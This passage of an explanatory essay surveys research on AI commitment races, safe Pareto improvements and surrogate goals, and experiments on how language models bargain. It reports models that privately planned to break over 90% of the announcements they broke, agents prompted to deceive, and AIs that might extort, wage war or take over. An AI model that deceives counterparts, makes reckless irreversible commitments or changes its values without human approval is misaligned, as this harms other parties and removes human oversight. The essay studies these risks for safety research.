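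Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the countries play a "token game" first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their choices together. They have agreed in advance on a lottery over real actions for each combination of choices, and they carry out the actions it selects. For example, if A writes "navy" and B writes "announcement", A gets 8 and B gets −1 with probability two thirds. Otherwise, A gets −1 and B gets 8. On average, A gets 5 and B gets 2.

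| A's choice, B's choice | Payoffs by default | Average payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the default payoff, plus 2. (For two navies, the 2025 version of the paper lists −5.5, but its formula gives −4.) This changes the scale of the payoffs but not how each country ranks its options, including gambles between them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the countries choose as they would have by default. If so, neither country does worse on average, and neither has to inspect how the other decided.

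War can still happen in the token game. If both sides write "navy", the lottery gives them a 50% chance of joint control and a 50% chance of war, and they must accept the result.

The method also fails in the basic bargaining problem. In Chicken, the outcomes that give driver A 7 and 2 are both efficient. A token game can't make either better for A without making it worse for B, so A's payoffs of 7 and 2 must stay the same. But all of A's payoffs must be multiplied by one number and then increased or decreased by another, and the only way to do this without changing 7 and 2 is to leave every payoff unchanged. The crash therefore still gives A 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games, no rescaling of this kind works if the outcomes the players might reach include two or more efficient outcomes with different payoffs. This result doesn't apply to the seaway dispute because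 the countries had overlooked outcomes with a larger total to share.

If the players could prove what they would have done by default, they could replace the crash and leave every other outcome unchanged. They would reveal that both were going to go straight, then do something better instead. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when all players can prove what they would have done, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever they might otherwise reach an inefficient outcome. Renegotiation programs do much the same thing by running the original programs first. But people and institutions can rarely give such proof. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest one exception, a player who everyone knows is planning to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper.

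They also study promises never to use certain actions, as in disarmament. Deciding whether a game has any safe Pareto improvement of this kind is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every game. Even if agents can make the necessary promises, they may struggle to work out which ones would help.

### When the agents have secrets

Both approaches assume that the players know each other's payoffs. Otherwise, they may not be able to tell which fallbacks would benefit both sides.

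Suppose A and B could replace a war over territory with a lottery. A privately believes it would win the war 70% of the time, B privately believes it would win 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of a tenth of the territory. A would reject any lottery that gave it less than a 60% chance, and B would reject any that gave A more than a 50% chance, so there is no lottery both would accept. If fighting cost each side three tenths of the territory, both would accept any lottery that gave A a chance between 40% and 70%. Disagreement about strength is thus easier to overcome when war is very destructive, but the agents still have to find a lottery that both accept.

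The summary of the paper says that extending the theorem to private information should be straightforward, because programs could disclose that information on condition that the other side doesn't exploit it. DiGiovanni and colleagues still listed this as future work in 2025. They also noted that if one player moves first, its decision to use a renegotiation program could reveal private information to the other. For example, if A offers to replace the doomsday device with an ordinary fight, B may conclude that A especially fears the device, and so demand 90%.

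## Whether agents reason well enough before they commit

Renegotiation clauses, proportional refusal and other safeguards against incompatible demands protect an AI only if the AI, or whoever built it, thinks of them in time. An AI that commits before it learns to bargain may already have ruled them out. The reply that capable agents would avoid premature commitments therefore depends on agents getting good at this kind of reasoning before they make, or inherit, commitments they can't undo.

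### Power may come before bargaining skill

Kokotajlo has answered the objection that any AI clever enough to kill everyone would be too clever for a commitment race. He hopes this is true but doesn't find it obvious, because a powerful AI could still become a consequentialist in his narrow sense. Its developers might build it that way, since the standard theories of rational choice recommend something close to best-responding. It might pick up these ideas from its environment early on, before it has good judgment. Or this way of choosing might work well in tasks without other agents and in many tasks with them. By the time the AI could rewrite itself into something wiser, it might already be thinking about commitment races in a way that pushes it to commit early.

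An AI could even know that it is immature and commit anyway. Suppose it needs a year to learn to bargain well, and believes its rival has a 10% chance each month of locking in a demand for 6 of the pie's 10 slices. If it waits, the rival has only a 28% chance of still being uncommitted at the end of the year, in which case they can split the pie evenly. Otherwise it gets 4 slices, so waiting is worth about 4.3 slices. If it demands 6 slices now, it gets them unless the rival is doing the same, in which case both get nothing. If the chance of that is 10%, committing is worth 5.4 slices. So it commits, and a rival with the same beliefs commits too, which leaves both with nothing.

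DiGiovanni adds that an AI can be powerful enough to bargain over high stakes without being especially good at bargaining. In his view, skill at single-agent problems, or at problems where everyone wants the same outcome, doesn't imply skill at commitment races. Better technology helps with natural obstacles, but in bargaining the obstacle is another agent, whose abilities may be growing too. He finds commitment races surprisingly subtle, and thinks they would be unfamiliar even to a generally intelligent agent that hadn't reflected on them. He considers it complacent to expect that early AGIs will definitely understand them better than human specialists.

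The ability to make commitments may also develop early because it is useful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts incentives to build AI systems that can make credible commitments, since these often help parties cooperate. It warns that the same ability can prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and can enable extortion and brinkmanship. These incentives don't ensure that an AI will know when to use the ability.

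People could also make the mistake on an AI's behalf. DiGiovanni's example is a developer who trains an AI to demand a fair share and refuse unfair demands, with no protection in case its counterpart has a different idea of fairness.

Defenders of the reply can say that an AI this hasty would make too many other rash decisions to become powerful. This argument has some merit, since developers would notice and retrain an AI that kept acting rashly. But they can only correct mistakes whose effects they see, and in Kokotajlo's story of the two AIs with different definitions of bullying, nothing goes wrong until the AIs meet many years later. People who know the theory can get into such conflicts too. One commenter on his post had seen groups of people, some with an interest in the theory of rational agents, get stuck in permanent mutual punishment because they were following slightly different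 principles.

### Would AIs inherit human competence?

Wei Dai and Kokotajlo discussed what would happen if AIs learned from people how to handle threats. Dai thinks people are terrible at this. Many give in to empty threats of hell, heroes in popular films give in to villains, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. An AI that learns from humans, or defers to them on these questions, might do about as badly, and might even do worse because future threats could be unlike any in human history.

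Kokotajlo agreed that people are bad at this but pointed out that society mostly functions anyway. If AIs with only human competence took over the world, he would expect them to talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually set up norms and a stable government. As an example, he said that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

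Dai answered that today's technology limits how badly people can exploit each other. Exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work and can't make them so unhappy that they rebel. A superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI with the exploiter's goals and let it take over. Kokotajlo's example also depends on a government that is already stronger than the kidnappers. AIs in a commitment race may have no such authority above them, and they might fight before creating one.

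Kokotajlo agreed with Dai that AIs that defer to humans would be roughly as competent as the humans they defer to, although AIs that learn from humans could in principle surpass them. If AI does lead to a really nasty conflict, he thinks there is a good chance that the cause will be deference to humans, and a similar or possibly larger chance that it will be people building naive consequentialists. Dai suggested that AIs could learn from people with better intuitions about such problems, or that researchers could work out how philosophical reasoning should be done, so that AIs could do it better than we do.

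Language models don't bargain exactly as people do, even though they learn from human writing. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare the models with human subjects in strategic games. The models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to a Nash equilibrium than the people were.

Not all of these differences make conflict less likely. In one of the studies, models played the ultimatum game, which is the game behind Yudkowsky's $10 example. Models with greater reasoning ability came closer to the textbook solution, in which the responder accepts any positive offer. People refuse many such offers, which makes greedy offers unprofitable. If better reasoning removes that habit, it produces the kind of coward that Kokotajlo worries about. A model that reasoned further might recover the habit, as Yudkowsky did, but it might already have made commitments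 by then.

### Reasons for optimism

Kokotajlo expects AIs to handle commitment races better than people do, though he isn't very confident and still treats the problem as one of his main priorities. He argues that agents who understand the problem have a reason to stop being consequentialists. He adds that most agents won't start out as consequentialists unless someone builds them that way, because learning or evolution will have given them defences against exploitation.

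One such defence would be a detector that checks every action the AI considers. If the detector classifies an action as letting the AI be exploited, the AI doesn't take it. The detector could miss a clever trick or reject a good deal, but Kokotajlo suspects that designers could deal with most of these problems. The AI could improve the detector by moral reasoning while applying the current version to that reasoning, so that nobody could argue the AI out of its defences. DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough, because an opponent may have committed to an aggressive demand without expecting to meet a detector.

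AIs could also learn from history. In some cultures, people could bind themselves by oath, and they lost a lot of status if they broke their word. Kokotajlo thinks the historical record can show which ideas of fairness helped people with different interests coordinate without rewarding exploiters, and how well those ideas worked between cultures. He suspects that a wise human might do better in a commitment race than any simple formal decision theory, and that AIs with messy, learned habits could therefore be safer than ones that follow a formula.

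His proposal that an AI should postpone thinking about its adversaries bears most directly on maturity. The AI's designers can also postpone decisions, by not building in a bargaining strategy. DiGiovanni also favours leaving most of the choice of strategy to smarter AIs, as long as people make sure that something like safe Pareto improvements is in place before it's too late. But an AI has to understand commitment races fairly well to know which thoughts to postpone. Kokotajlo hopes AIs will gain that understanding before they stumble on too much information about each other.

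DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how an agent might make some commitments early and still think before making others. Before bargaining begins, each agent can make partial commitments, gain new abilities, think, or choose whether to learn what the other has committed to. An agent might bind itself early to delegate to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, or publish strong norms of impartiality that others can audit, and wait to set its actual demands until it knows more.

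Bob could try to exploit the delay by committing to a high demand while Alice is still thinking. She can discourage him by refusing to learn about his commitments, since he gains nothing from a commitment that can't influence her. But Bob might do the same, and then neither would know what the other had committed to. DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume that the two will have accurate beliefs about each other or reach a Nash equilibrium. It shows that agents can make partial commitments instead of committing to everything now or to nothing, though choosing the right ones still takes good judgment early on.

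DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and notes that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical ideas of fairness. But he disagrees with people who treat a peaceful outcome as nearly certain.

### How early decisions could rule out a safeguard

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni explains why he isn't more confident that AIs will use safe Pareto improvements by default. AIs or the people overseeing them might rule out these improvements by mistake, and general progress in AI might not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways to bargain.

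A sensible rule made for another purpose could stop an AI from guarding against threats. Suppose developers strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting away from the goals they intended. Later, a war between AIs wipes out humanity. The surviving AI might want to adopt a surrogate goal so that future threats would target something harmless, but nobody is left to approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult humans. The developers would have to think of this exception in advance, and the AI would have to recognise a genuine surrogate goal.

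The order of decisions can matter too. If an AI adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands, it has something to lose from threats against that goal, and so a reason not to demand too much. If it chooses its demands first, it doesn't yet have that reason, and a counterpart worried about inflated demands might refuse to take part. Early attitudes to decision theory could also influence later AIs, because agents don't automatically correct them.

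The Center plans to test whether current models make mistakes of this kind. The tests will ask, for example:

- whether a model endorses or suggests an irreversible commitment that could rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for one;
- whether it fails to propose a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help;
- whether it can recognise such an improvement after reading a definition, and reason correctly about other parties' incentives;
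- whether it looks for relevant information before a high-stakes decision when it has the time and tools to do so.

The researchers plan to start with conversations, then have AI agents negotiate through subagents, and finally use richer simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The agenda links to a preliminary example but gives no failure rates. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives more detail on how he would run the tests and which behaviour he would count as unambiguously bad.

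The Center's evidence is so far anecdotal. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some tasks. The Center hopes that simple measures, such as giving models good explanations of the idea, will improve their behaviour. Training a model to be wary of commitments in general could backfire, because the model might also put off the commitments that make safe Pareto improvements possible. DiGiovanni has suggested the more modest measure of telling AIs to be cautious whenever they think they must settle a difficult question of decision theory without consulting humans.

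### Experiments with language models

Some experiments already let language models play games through programs that can read each other. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) began by testing whether models understand such programs. It collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. The models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices, which matters for bargaining because proportional refusal depends on randomising.

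Next, they had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense. One type of agent was told only to maximise its own payoff. Another was also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third was also told to deceive where this helped. Each pair played ten rounds, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. They repeated every match-up ten times.

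The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents were only moderately exploited. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated evolution among the three types, purely self-interested agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were stable, so which type survived could depend on the starting mixture.

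This gives some reason to hope that AIs will be able to verify conditional commitments, at least when the commitments are short programs. Newer models would probably read them more accurately. But the agents could rewrite their programs after every round, so a bad one did limited damage. Neither game involved dividing something to which the agents had incompatible claims. The programs also examined their opponents' code much less after the first round, as the agents came to rely on what had happened in earlier rounds, which two AIs that bargain only once could not do.

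Models may also disagree about what counts as a commitment. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games of ten rounds each, in groups made up of one model or several. In each round, an agent formed a private plan, publicly announced an action and then acted. Where deception was most common, agents had privately planned to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

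Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as nonbinding. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so experience didn't bring the models to a shared understanding, at least not quickly. A commitment that its maker considers binding won't deter a counterpart that thinks it isn't, and both may then hold firm.

Better strategic reasoning doesn't reliably produce peace either. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a repeated game in which agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. The players were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. When they knew which round would be last, conflict broke out in every game observed. This fits the backward reasoning of the centipede game.

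*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they are allowed to reason first. It also cites reports that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, failures of cooperation among AI agents are "not merely a consequence of insufficient reasoning". Defecting is the best choice for each player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents need a way to make cooperation worthwhile, such as conditional commitments, and more reasoning helps only if it leads them to use one.

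Some prompts in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests of AI safety risks, include a statement that the other party has signed a binding agreement, with significant penalties, to take a certain action. If that action were to go straight in a game of Chicken, swerving would avoid a crash, but a model that always swerves gives others a reason to commit first. A high score for avoiding crashes could therefore reflect either good judgment or a tendency to yield regardless of the situation.

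How a model bargains also depends heavily on its instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied AI agents negotiating in supply chains. The level of patience requested in the prompt was by far the strongest influence on how the agents divided the gains, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. Whoever writes the prompt may therefore choose much of the bargaining strategy, perhaps without knowing anything about commitment races.

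### What today's models can show about later ones

A reader of the Center's agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves, and how tests on current models could be relevant to them. DiGiovanni replied that safety researchers often study current AIs to prepare for dangerous ones, and that he saw no reason this approach should work less well for bargaining. The agenda itself is more cautious, acknowledging that evidence from current models may not transfer well and that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts.

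Generalizing from today's models is less of a problem for the premise about maturity than for claims about superintelligence. That premise concerns the first AIs with the power to make dangerous commitments, and those may resemble today's models more than they resemble an ideal reasoner. If a model that is excellent at programming readily endorses a reckless commitment, this shows that skill at programming doesn't guarantee good judgment about commitments. That gap may not last, since the next model might do better or a short explanation might fix the problem.

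Good results would be harder to interpret. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner warn that text about game strategies in the training data may have influenced the programs their agents wrote. Similarly, a model trained on text about commitment races could recognise one in a test but miss one in a real negotiation where nobody uses the term. Two models that each passed every test of foresight separately could also still choose incompatible demands.

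A trend across several generations of models would be more informative than any single score. The premise would become more plausible if models learned to recognise premature commitments before they could bind themselves and their successors. To measure this, researchers could let models decide when to lock in a demand, make the decision irreversible, and give them an incentive to commit first. None of the experiments described here combines these features.
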